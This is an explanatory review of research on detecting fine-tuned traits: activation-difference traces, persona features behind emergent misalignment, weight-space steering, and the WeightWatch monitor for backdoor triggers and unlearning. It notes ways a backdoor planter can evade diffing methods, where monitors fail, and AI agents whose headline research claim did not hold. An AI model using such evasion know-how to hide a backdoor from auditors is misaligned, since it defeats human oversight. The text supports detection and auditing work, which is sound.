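### Why unrelated text carries a trace

Every document in the cake-baking data is about cake, so a constant bias towards cake helps the model predict the documents during fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model learns this bias and then applies it to text on other subjects too. They regard this as a form of overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training data that do not hold elsewhere.

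If they are right, removing the bias should make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. They tested this by swapping in the base model's component along δ, as Blank and colleagues did with their subliminal students. With u as the unit vector along δ, the new activation is

h′ − ((h′ − h) · u) u

In the earlier example, u is (0, 0, 1), so the weather activation (4.2, −0.1, 2) becomes (4.2, −0.1, 1). Only the third entry returns to its base-model value.

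In all three models tested, the swap made predictions of the fine-tuning documents clearly worse. Predictions of ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected. They got slightly worse in Gemma, but replacing the activation along other directions worsened them about as much, probably because fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations more overall.

A random vector can be a poor control because it may lie along a direction that has little effect on the later layers. Replacing the activation along it would then do little, and any other vector would look important by comparison. Minder and colleagues instead used differences between pairs of the base model's own activations on chat data as controls. These had effects close to zero in the Qwen and Llama models.

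The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the direction to predict its training documents. But it measured only how well the model predicts text, so it does not show that the model relies on the same direction when it repeats a false fact in conversation.

Low-rank training does not explain the trace either. Three of the false-fact organisms were retrained with full fine-tuning on each of three models, and their traces were slightly stronger than those of the LoRA versions.

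### What mixing in other text does

A constant bias towards cake increases the training loss if the training data also contains text about other things. To test this, Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added different amounts of unrelated web text. Adding a tenth as much web text as synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. With twice as much web text as synthetic documents, steered answers were almost no closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones.

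The planted beliefs sometimes weakened along with the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the trace, but the model also accepted the false facts less. The trace may therefore have disappeared partly because the beliefs were weaker. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the trace shrank while the beliefs weakened much less.

Emergent misalignment also survived when Minder and colleagues retrained the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice mixed with ordinary chat data. Mixing weakened the trace, but the frequency of misaligned answers depended far more on the kind of advice than on whether the data was mixed, so a fainter trace does not mean that a model is safer. Some of the trace remained, and the agent with activation differences still outperformed the best chat-only agent.

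### Does this work on ordinary post-training?

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant with a broad mixture of data, which doesn't bias the model towards any single subject. Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found almost nothing in the activation differences. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "on the basis of", at a single position, and it is unclear whether they were related to chat training.

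This null result is partly due to the test. Words like "culinary" identify a model trained on recipes, but no short list would identify one trained to be a helpful assistant. The judge also had only a general description of chat training to compare the tokens with, because the developers had not released the chat data.

Three models trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images were a more realistic test. Fine-tuning left very faint traces in them, yet an agent that saw only the activation differences described the fine-tuning better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The advantage mostly disappeared when the agent could also send five prompts. This agent could not send images, and it often started with the right hypothesis but then drifted away from it.

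In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the way researchers build an organism makes it unusually easy to read. They gave each small model one of three quirks: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so the versions showed it about equally often. This avoids the problem with the Llama model above, where the trait and the trace weakened together.

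The most realistic of the seven training methods used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat the model's original DPO stage with some of the data altered to contain the quirk. The resulting models were often harder to read than models given the quirk in separate fine-tuning afterwards. Otherwise, no training method made reading consistently easier or harder across the quirks, models and reading techniques.

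The largest drop came from using an organism's answers to train a student built on a different base model. The students generally had the quirk about as strongly as their teachers but were much harder to read. All of these models had only about a billion weights, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. Still, the results suggest that the 91 per cent success rate depends as much on how the 33 organisms were made as on the method.

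Preference training alone does not seem to hide a trait. When Wang, Bau and Wallace applied the logit lens to an organism's own activations, without subtracting the base model's, organisms trained with DPO were easier to read than those trained on example answers. The link with general knowledge mentioned earlier was clear only for these readings, where the correlation was 0.76. For activation differences it was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero with 19 organisms.

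Looking inside the model may not be necessary. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the two models' next-token scores on unrelated text and lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens for every mixture of narrow and ordinary data, and its lists helped an agent more. This fits a result from Minder and colleagues, who found more relevant tokens in later layers than in the middle one, although steering worked best from the middle.

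Both methods still depend on the trait having some effect on the model's activations on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that someone planting a backdoor can defeat both methods by adding a training penalty for changes on prompts without the trigger, though this did not defeat methods that analyse the weights.

### Comparing features

A list of tokens works well for topics like cats or cake, but less well for a trait like sarcasm, because a sarcastic answer can use almost any words. Another approach is to divide the activations into smaller parts and identify which ones changed during fine-tuning.

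A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to do this. It rewrites an activation as a sum of directions from a large, fixed collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is called a feature, and f is its strength in this activation. Training pushes the network to reconstruct the activation accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, which is what "sparse" means. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so researchers find out what one represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

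Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method to study why narrow training on bad answers makes GPT-4o broadly harmful. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using part of the model's pretraining data. They then ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They measured how much each feature's average activation increased after fine-tuning and numbered the features from largest increase to smallest.

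They then tested the top 1,000 features by steering the original GPT-4o with each one's direction and looking for misaligned answers. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

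The strongest, feature 10, was most active in the pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learns such characters during pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens them, because a villain or a sarcastic adviser would plausibly give those answers. The model would then show the characters' other habits too.

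The ranking was a useful filter, but it could not have replaced the steering test. Nine features increased in activation more than the toxic persona feature did, but none controlled misalignment as strongly. Of the final ten features, only four ranked in the top 100, and one ranked 573rd.

The increase in feature 10 perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had selected the feature using some of the same models. Mixing good and bad training examples produced a more useful result. Feature 10 rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers first appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Monitoring feature 10 might therefore reveal a problem before ordinary testing does.

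Unlike the Activation Difference Lens, this procedure started from a known behaviour and prompts that elicit it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also tried ranking the features on the fine-tuning data instead. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so an investigator might have noticed them by reading what each feature represents. But this ranking requires the training data, and the steering test still required a way to recognise misaligned answers. They caution that their fine-tuning was short and narrow, which probably made the relevant features stand out. Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal with sparse autoencoders on their own organisms.

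A sparse autoencoder trained before fine-tuning may also have no feature for something the model learned later. Crosscoders are meant to address this by learning one set of features from both models together. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model. If the direction in the base model is close to zero, the feature may be new. It may also be a false alarm, because training the crosscoder to use few features can make a shared feature look specific to one model. In earlier work, Minder and colleagues corrected for this problem and used crosscoders to find several interpretable changes from chat training.

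## How can a trait be a direction in weight space?

To treat a weight change as a direction, we list the entries of every matrix in ΔW in a fixed order, as one long weight vector. For a model with seven billion weights, this vector can have seven billion entries, but we can add, scale and compare such vectors just like short ones.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced this kind of calculation in 2022 and called it task arithmetic. They subtracted a base model's weights, θ₀, from the weights of a model fine-tuned for some task. The result is a task vector, τ, and adding a multiple of it to the base model gives a new model:

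θ′ = θ₀ + ατ

With α = 1, this is the fine-tuned model. With α = 0.5, it lies halfway between the two models, and with α = −1 it lies equally far from the base model on the opposite side, where the ability should be weaker than in the base model. Adding two task vectors should give a model both abilities. Fine-tuning does not guarantee these effects, because training never passes through most of these points, so researchers have to test whether the models there behave sensibly.

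### Adding a personality

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) applied task arithmetic to the Big Five. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for the high end and one for the low end of each trait, using 10,000 example dialogues per copy. They subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get ten personality vectors, then added each vector to the original model at 20 strengths, from α = 0.1 to α = 2. They interviewed each resulting model using a 44-item personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

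The scores correlated with α at above 0.9. The traits kept getting stronger when α exceeded 1, which moves the model further than fine-tuning did. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, whereas a method that adjusts the activations of selected neurons only moved it between 3.0 and 4.2. But covering the wider range took two separately trained vectors, one to raise agreeableness and one to lower it.

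Combining traits was harder. Sun and colleagues added five vectors at once, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The correlation between the intended and measured personality averaged 0.58. It rose to 0.65 when they first set a random half of each vector's entries to zero and doubled the rest, which leaves fewer entries where two vectors interfere. Describing the personality in the prompt did better, at 0.83. But when they analysed the wording of the models' 300-word self-descriptions instead, prompting scored 0.29 and the thinned-out vectors 0.30, so some of prompting's lead may come from how models answer questionnaires.

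They also report that the vectors work in other models fine-tuned from the same Llama model, including a Korean one and one that interprets images. An auditor could therefore build a trait vector on a base model and try it on models fine-tuned from that base.

### Subtracting the opposite trait

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including the length and format of the training answers. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained ten LoRA adapters, an amplifier and a suppressor for each Big Five trait. They trained a control adapter in the same way, but with instructions not to vary on any of the traits. The control still changed how often Llama wrongly apologised when a user challenged a correct answer, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did.

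Contrastive weight steering, which researchers proposed in 2025, is designed to cancel such side effects. Like persona vectors, it starts from the model's answers to system prompts for the trait and for its opposite. The researchers remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. Because the prompt is gone, each copy has to learn to give these answers without instructions. The trait direction is the difference between the two copies:

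w = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding a multiple of w to the base model's weights should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it. Researchers can try the same operation on any model fine-tuned from that base.

Suppose a model has three weights. Training one copy on flattering answers changes them by (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and training another on blunt answers changes them by (−0.3, 0.3, 0.1). Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives w = (0.8, 0, 0). The base weights cancel because both copies started from them. The changes to the second and third weights, which might have made both copies' answers shorter or more formal, also cancel.

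The subtraction cannot cancel anything that differs between the two sets of answers. If the flattering answers are also longer, w will contain a push towards longer answers. It will also combine "more flattering" with "less blunt", which may be separate changes in the model.

The shared part can be large. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft, describes 134 adapters trained on Qwen3.5-4B, each for one personality adjective. The first stage trained the models to prefer answers that fit the adjective, and about 8 per cent of an adapter's squared length typically lay along one direction shared by all of them. The second stage trained the models to imitate their own reflections and conversations in character, and the figure was 15 per cent. Adding the shared direction from the second stage to the base model turned practical advice into first-person drama,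 such as "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". Averaging the adapters would keep this habit, while subtracting one adapter from another would mostly cancel it.

Removing a shared component can also damage the trait. Baines and colleagues found a direction that cleanly separated all ten trait adapters from the original model. They hoped to improve the adapters by shifting them along this direction, but the adapters lost their traits.

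### Does weight steering work better than activation steering?

Contrastive weight steering has been compared with activation steering that uses persona vectors built from the same kind of data. The first test measured flattery on questions less like the training examples than those in earlier evaluations. Activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone.

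They also created a model that relies too much on the user by fine-tuning it on arithmetic problems where the user always suggested the right answer. They then tested it on problems where the user's suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering again reduced this reliance more than activation steering did.

The test for "evil" used multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically. When the model answered directly, the effect of activation steering carried over less well to these questions. When the model reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the format, and activation steering more often led to a final choice that did not match the reasoning.

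The last test used a model fine-tuned never to refuse school maths problems. The researchers wanted it to refuse harmful requests written in the style of those problems, but built the refusal direction only from blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering worked, while activation steering with the same refusal data did not. Mixing the refusals into the original fine-tuning data also worked surprisingly well, so a developer who controls the training may not need steering.

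These tests were simple, and the researchers tried only one form of activation steering. They checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. But they did little to optimise weight steering, so it may work better than it did in these tests.

Someone outside the team ran an informal comparison that was less favourable. The aim was to make a model give less weight to authority in moral judgments without changing how much weight it gives to care for others:

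| Method | Change in authority score | Unwanted change in care score |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully written prompt | −2.98 | −1.64 |
| Mean-difference activation steering | −1.93 | −1.72 |
| Weight steering | −0.89 | −0.49 |

Weight steering had one of the smallest effects of the 14 methods, but it ran at a gentler setting than the others, so the comparison does not show that it is a weaker method. Its side effect was 55 per cent as large as the intended change, the same proportion as for the prompt and lower than the 89 per cent for the mean difference.

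Some of weight steering's advantage may come from training and not from working with weights. Weight steering uses gradient descent, whereas a persona vector is only an average of activations. Gröger and colleagues found that trained activation vectors steered much better than extracted ones.

AI agents ran a relevant test in a paper that a human expert rejected. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research question behind *Persona Cartography* before that work was public. The agents had six days and $3,000 for model use. They built weight vectors for five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) in Qwen and Llama models. They reported that vectors from repeated runs for one trait had higher cosine similarities than vectors from runs for different traits. Their headline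 claim failed when they gave a rival steering method the same training budget, and they conceded in the final paper that weight steering was no better than activation steering when both had the same capacity.

David Africa, one of the researchers behind *Persona Cartography*, reviewed the agents' paper and gave it 2 out of 6. He objected that the five traits seemed hand-picked and that the results did not extend to ten. The agents trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list for it, so a model could score well by learning only the vocabulary. They compared their directions with random perpendicular ones, but not with a model fine-tuned on general instructions, which would have shown how much different fine-tuning runs have in common.

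Africa was not a neutral judge, because he knew that AI had written the paper and he had already answered the question in his own way. But the agents' own automated review also criticised the choice of traits and the word lists. The matched comparison is a good idea and worth repeating with better traits and measurements.

### How far can the weights move?

Weight arithmetic can work because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Let f be some measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer, and let g be its gradient, which lists how fast f changes with each weight. For a small step,

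f(θ₀ + kw) ≈ f(θ₀) + k(g · w)

The change is proportional to k, and the changes from two vectors add up. The approximation leaves out terms that grow faster than k, so both properties should fail for large steps.

The experiments broadly support this. Sun and colleagues found that instruction-following got worse when the strengths of five personality vectors added up to more than 2. In a similar test on the same Llama model, Baines and colleagues found that scores on a general knowledge test became much more likely to drop once the combined strength passed about 2. Larger models seemed to tolerate higher combined strengths.

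The combined effect of several trait vectors can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects, even before the model breaks down. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* used that sum to predict the effects of ten mixtures of Big Five directions, and the typical error was 53 per cent of the predicted change. The mixtures did affect behaviour, but a user could not set each trait independently.

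The effects of editing weights are easier to see in image generators. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of about 65,000 LoRA adapters, each of which makes an image generator draw one particular synthetic face. The collection labels each adapter with attributes such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "bald". They fitted a regression on about 5,700 of these adapters to predict baldness from the raw weights. They then added increasing multiples of the regression direction to the adapter for a face with a full head of hair, and the hairline receded until the person was bald. Regression directions worked poorly for steering in Frising and Balcells' activation experiments, however, so a direction that predicts a trait well can be good for editing it in one setting but not in another.

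Grävinghoff and colleagues also added random noise to the adapters. Large amounts of noise in the raw weights turned the faces into texture. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each adapter and reconstructs it, and added noise to the compressed version. This distorted the faces but left them recognizable as faces, even though the noise was as large, relative to the normal variation, as it had been in the raw weights.

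The adapters probably occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights. Moving along the baldness direction turns one usable adapter into another, while adding random noise usually produces an unusable one. So raw weight space can have good trait directions without being robust in general.

### What does a cosine between weight vectors mean?

A positive cosine between two weight vectors means that, on balance, the two fine-tunings moved the same weights in the same direction. For LoRA, we should compare the products BA rather than the separate factors, because doubling B and halving A would change both factors but leave the model unchanged.

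Rank-1 adapters show what the comparison measures. One adapter changes a matrix by b₁a₁ and another by b₂a₂, where a is the input direction that triggers the change and b is the output direction. The cosine of the two changes is

cos(b₁, b₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

If two adapters' output directions have a cosine of 0.9 and their input directions a cosine of 0.1, their weight changes have a cosine of only 0.09. Two adapters can therefore push a model towards nearly the same trait but have a low cosine because different inputs trigger them. Adapters for different traits can also have a high cosine, since they may share a side effect of the training method.

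In Baines and colleagues' Llama model, every amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with the suppressor for the same trait. Reversing an adapter also reversed its effect. They tested this on Gemma-3-27B, whose responses become frustrated and desperate when it cannot solve a puzzle. Multiplying the neuroticism amplifier by −1 calmed the responses about as much as the trained suppressor did.

Opposite traits do not always have opposite weight changes. In the preference training, a teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers. In versions where the teacher did not write both, amplifiers and suppressors did not end up on opposite sides of the original model. For the 134 adjective adapters, the relation between opposites also depended on the training method. After preference training, adapters for adjectives from opposite ends of a Big Five trait had an average cosine of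 −0.08, compared with +0.24 for adjectives from the same end. After the stage in which the models imitated their own writing, the average for opposite adjectives was +0.12.

### Same base model, different base models

*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) explains why separate runs on one base model tend to align. Every LoRA adapter starts with B = 0, so every run starts from the base model. If the runs also use the same data, they have the same gradient g at the start. Early training reduces the loss, so each run moves partly along −g, whatever the random initial values in A.

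Let u and v be the directions of two such runs, each scaled to length 1, and let μ be the average direction over all possible starting values. Because the runs are independent, their average cosine is

E[u · v] = μ · μ = |μ|²

This is positive because every run has a component along −g, so the average μ cannot be zero. But the proof assumes that g is fixed, and a real gradient changes during training. The result also holds only on average, so a particular pair of runs can still have a negative cosine.

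*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* reports retraining the adapters for 40 of the adjectives with the same data but new random values in A. The average cosine between the old and new adapters for the same adjective was positive but only 0.018.

The first training step shows why. Let G be the gradient for one weight matrix and η the step size. Since B starts at zero, the first step makes it −ηGAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The weight change is then

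ΔW = BA = −ηGAᵀA

Multiplying by AᵀA keeps roughly the part of G that lies in the input directions A covers. At rank 64, A covers 64 of the 2,560 input directions. Two random choices of 64 directions overlap by 64 / 2,560 = 0.025 on average, so even if two runs have identical gradients, their first weight updates have a cosine of about 0.025.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to recognise a trait by its cosine. The average cosine of +0.24 between similar adjectives comes from adapters that all started with the same A. With different starting values, it would probably shrink to less than 0.01. Still, for each of the 40 retrained adapters, the closest of the 134 originals was the one for the same adjective. An auditor should therefore compare a cosine with the cosines for other traits instead of using a fixed threshold.

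Different base models usually have no common gradient, and their weights may not even correspond entry by entry. An attention head compares two tokens by taking the dot product of a query and a key, which are vectors it computes from the tokens' activations. The dot product stays the same if we reorder the entries of both vectors in the same way, or flip the sign of the same entry in both. For example, (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 11. If we swap the entries and flip the sign of the new first one, we get (−2, 1) · (−4, 3), which is also 11. Two base models can therefore do the same computation with weights that differ in order and sign. The entries of the values, which carry the information that attention passes on, can be reordered and sign-flipped in a similar way.

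Kawamoto and colleagues use this to limit how similar adapters from different base models can be. They divide each adapter into blocks, one for each attention head in each query or value matrix. If p and q are the fractions of the two adapters' squared lengths that lie in a block of width d, then

average squared cosine ≤ sum over blocks of pq / d

Their example has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Counting queries and values separately gives 12 × 12 × 2 = 288 blocks, each of width 64. If every block has an equal share of the squared length, p and q are both 1/288, and the bound is

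288 × (1/288)² / 64 = 1 / 18,432

The square root is about 0.0074, so the typical size of the cosine is at most that. The average cosine is zero. The cosine would be 0.05 or more away from zero at most about 2 per cent of the time.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that reordering a model's entries before fine-tuning gives the same adapter as reordering them afterwards, which is reasonable if the starting values, data and training settings match. The second is that the two base models' orders and signs are independent and every arrangement is equally likely. The symmetry of attention allows this but does not guarantee it. This assumption clearly fails if one base model descends from the other, which is why the personality vectors could work in the Korean Llama.

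The figure of 0.0074 also depends on the equal shares. If each adapter made all its changes in the same single block, the bound would be 1/√64 = 0.125. Language models such as Llama and Qwen also encode a token's position by rotating fixed pairs of entries in the queries and keys. This rules out many of the reorderings in the proof, but it doesn't restrict the values.

Kawamoto and colleagues tested the idea with image-classification adapters for seven CLIP models, which match images with text. They could reliably identify an unknown adapter's base model from its cosine similarity to known adapters. They also summed the adapters from several base models and applied the same sum to every model. Average accuracy was nearly as high as when each model used only its own adapter, so adapters from other models had little effect. If trait vectors behave the same way, an auditor cannot use an "evil"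 vector from an unrelated base model.

### Monitoring a model through its weights

The contrastive weight steering paper also used its "evil" direction for monitoring. It compared models fine-tuned on data that causes emergent misalignment with models fine-tuned on harmless control data, computing the cosine between each model's weight change and the evil direction. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished the two groups, and it worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

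This kind of monitoring does not require a prompt that makes the model misbehave, so it could give a warning before any harmful behaviour appears. But the researchers built the direction from misbehaviour that people can recognise, so it may miss subtler kinds. It would also miss a model that did not learn a harmful disposition in training but reasons its way to a harmful plan while running. The researchers also doubt that a developer could decide what to do from a single, possibly unreliable number.

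Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, used a classifier instead of a single direction. He made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Four were left over from earlier work, and the rest belonged to four groups:

| Adapters | Number | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers | 10 | 11.2% |
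| Preference training towards harmful answers | 8 | 26.6% |
| Preference training towards unhelpful answers | 6 | 15.3% |
| Activation differences inserted into LoRA matrices | 10 | No valid result |

The last group has no valid result because those adapters made the model repeat tokens instead of writing sensible text.

For each adapter, Paul measured the size of the weight changes, how evenly they were spread over different directions, and how closely their main output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A classifier trained on these measurements separated every pair of groups perfectly. Size alone could not distinguish adapters trained towards harmful answers from those trained towards unhelpful ones.

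The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The test for harmful against unhelpful training had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The preference-trained adapters also shared a random seed, and those within each group differed mainly in the number of training steps. A test adapter could therefore be almost the same run as a training adapter, stopped earlier or later. New seeds and new data would make the test much harder, especially since changing LoRA's starting values can greatly reduce cosines.

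The classifier's score also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests a model answered, where 1 would mean that both measures put the adapters in the same order. This covers 24 adapters, made up of the healthy ones and both preference-trained groups. Some of the correlation must come from the difference between healthy and altered adapters, which the classifier had learned to detect. Within the group trained towards harmful answers, harmful compliance rose with the number of training steps (rank correlation 0.986), but this does not test the classifier.

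The classifier also failed on adapters made by a method it had not seen in training. It was trained to separate healthy adapters from preference-trained ones, and it scored every adapter made from activation differences as healthier than every preference-trained adapter. The activation-difference adapters were badly broken, so they do not represent a realistic threat well. Still, an auditor who does not know how an adapter was made could not trust a low score from this classifier.

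Paul also compared directions in the weights with directions in the activations that distinguished the two kinds of preference training. The largest cosine similarity was about 0.098. But the adapted matrices output queries and values, whose entries do not correspond to those of the residual stream, so a low cosine similarity is not evidence that the directions encode different things.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* avoids this problem by comparing cosines between traits. For every pair of adjectives, it computes the cosine between their adapters and the cosine between the activation shifts that prompts for those adjectives produce in the original model. The two sets of cosines correlated at 0.70, so adjectives with similar weight changes also tended to have similar effects on activations. However, the prompts used the same trait descriptions that had guided the adapters'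 training, and independently written descriptions might give a weaker correlation.

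## Can a weight change be split into readable parts?

A cosine between weight vectors treats each weight change as one long list of numbers and ignores what its matrices do with an input. Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps that information. It splits a matrix into a sum of terms, each of which responds to one input direction v and moves the output along one direction u:

ΔW x = σ₁ (v₁ · x) u₁ + σ₂ (v₂ · x) u₂ + …

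Each term has the same form as a rank-1 adapter. The vectors u and v have length 1. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular value σ is the strength of the term, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

Suppose that ΔW has the rows (1.2, 0.4) and (1.1, 1.2). Its decomposition is:

| Term | Input direction v | Output direction u | Singular value σ |
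|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 |

We can check the first term by multiplying ΔW by v₁, which gives (1.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6, 1.1 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.6) = (1.2, 1.6), or 2u₁. Multiplying ΔW by v₂ gives (−0.4, 0.3), or 0.5u₂. Every other input is a weighted sum of v₁ and v₂, so the two terms determine the matrix's output for every input.

Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves a term unchanged, so an output direction may point towards either more or less of a trait. A mean difference always points towards more of it.

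A LoRA adapter of rank r changes a weight matrix by a product BA, which has at most r singular values above zero. The singular value decomposition of BA does not depend on how training happened to factor the product into B and A, unlike the r columns of B.

### Which directions lie in the residual stream?

In each layer, only the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP write to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices writers. The model adds a writer's output directly to the residual stream, so each entry of the output direction u corresponds to one entry of an activation, and a cosine between the two is meaningful. The input direction v instead describes a pattern over the layer's internal units.

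The matrices that read from the residual stream have input directions in that stream, but their outputs are queries, keys, values or the MLP's internal units. This is why Paul's cosines between query and value changes and activation directions were hard to interpret. The input directions describe what the layer has learned to respond to rather than what it adds.

### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the output directions of the writer matrices to monitor fine-tuned models. They built on a 2024 finding by Samyak Jain and colleagues that safety training changes activations most along the top singular vectors of the weight change. The form of a training step also gives a mathematical reason to expect these vectors to reflect the training data. A step on an input x changes a matrix by −η g xᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the error signal. If the same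 x appears at every step, the changes add up to −η (g₁ + g₂ + …) xᵀ, which is a single term with x as its input direction. A phrase that appears in much of the training data should therefore leave a strong term.

Their method, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. For both writers in every layer, subtract the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Decompose each difference and keep the output directions with the 20 largest singular values, which makes 40 directions per layer.
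3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, compute its cosine similarity with the activation at every token, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Compute the same cosines for each new conversation, and flag it if any token falls outside a recorded range.
5. Widen the range to include the new value.

The detection rates below are for the first time a trigger appears, because step 5 widens the range and a second conversation with the same cosine would fall inside it. In practice, the method also keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, skips the last three layers, and ignores values that fall outside a range by less than 0.01.

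Zhong and Raghunathan proved a limit on the rate of false alarms. Take one direction and n harmless conversations from the same source, the newest of which is the one we are checking. Each of the n is equally likely to contain the highest cosine, so the newest sets a new high with probability 1/n. It sets a new low with probability 1/n as well, which gives 2/n for one direction and at most about 2t/n for t directions. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions. After 256,000 conversations, the bound is

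2 × 1,280 / 256,000 = 0.01

or 1 per cent. For the backdoor tests, they set the ranges on about 45,000 conversations, for which the bound would be 5.7 per cent, but the measured rates were below 1 per cent. The bound is loose partly because it counts a conversation several times if it falls outside several ranges. It also assumes that new conversations resemble the old ones, so a sudden influx of users writing in another language could cause many more false alarms.

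### Planted triggers and unlearned topics

Some of the tests used models with a backdoor, which refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The others used models that had gone through unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic. For those models, the monitor had to flag questions about that topic.

| Model | Conversations flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
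|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, several different triggers in one model | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, single trigger | 100% | 0.56% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, two triggers needed together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, several different triggers in one model | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor from poisoned preference training | 99.8% | 0.70% |
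| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned: harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and computer security | 36.2% | 0.74% |

WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered conversations in eight of nine backdoor setups, but only 66.7 per cent in the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers. The paper's headline claim wrongly gives the higher range for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI" that were common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with rare triggers, the share of prompts flagged before the model answered rose from 27 to 53 per cent. The share flagged by the end of the answer hardly changed, at 69.7 per cent, so common words cannot be the whole explanation.

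Detection also depended on the quality of the test models. In an earlier version of the paper, the fully fine-tuned models wrote incoherent answers, and WeightWatch flagged only 56 per cent of conversations for one kind of trigger. New training data fixed the models and raised the detection rates. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the method's range as 56 to 100 per cent, which seems to come from that earlier version.

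Even so, WeightWatch compares well with a simpler method that measures how far the two models' activations differ on each prompt. On five models with poisoned preference training, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7 per cent of triggered prompts. At a similar false positive rate, the simpler method caught over 96 per cent on two of the models but between 11.5 and 51.8 per cent on the other three.

In one of these five models, a single direction from the layer 4 weights cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal components of the activations could also separate them, but only when the data included hundreds of triggered prompts; ten were not enough. An auditor who does not know the trigger would have no triggered prompts to include.

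Detection rates for the unlearned models vary from 36 to 95 per cent, so a deliberate change to what a model knows does not always give a usable signal. The tests also somewhat favoured the method, because Zhong and Raghunathan removed conversations about the unlearned topic before they set the ranges, which nobody could do without already knowing the topic.

### An audit of three chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used WeightWatch to describe what fine-tuning changed. They passed a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they took the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise each group in at most ten words. They then searched the summaries for keywords.

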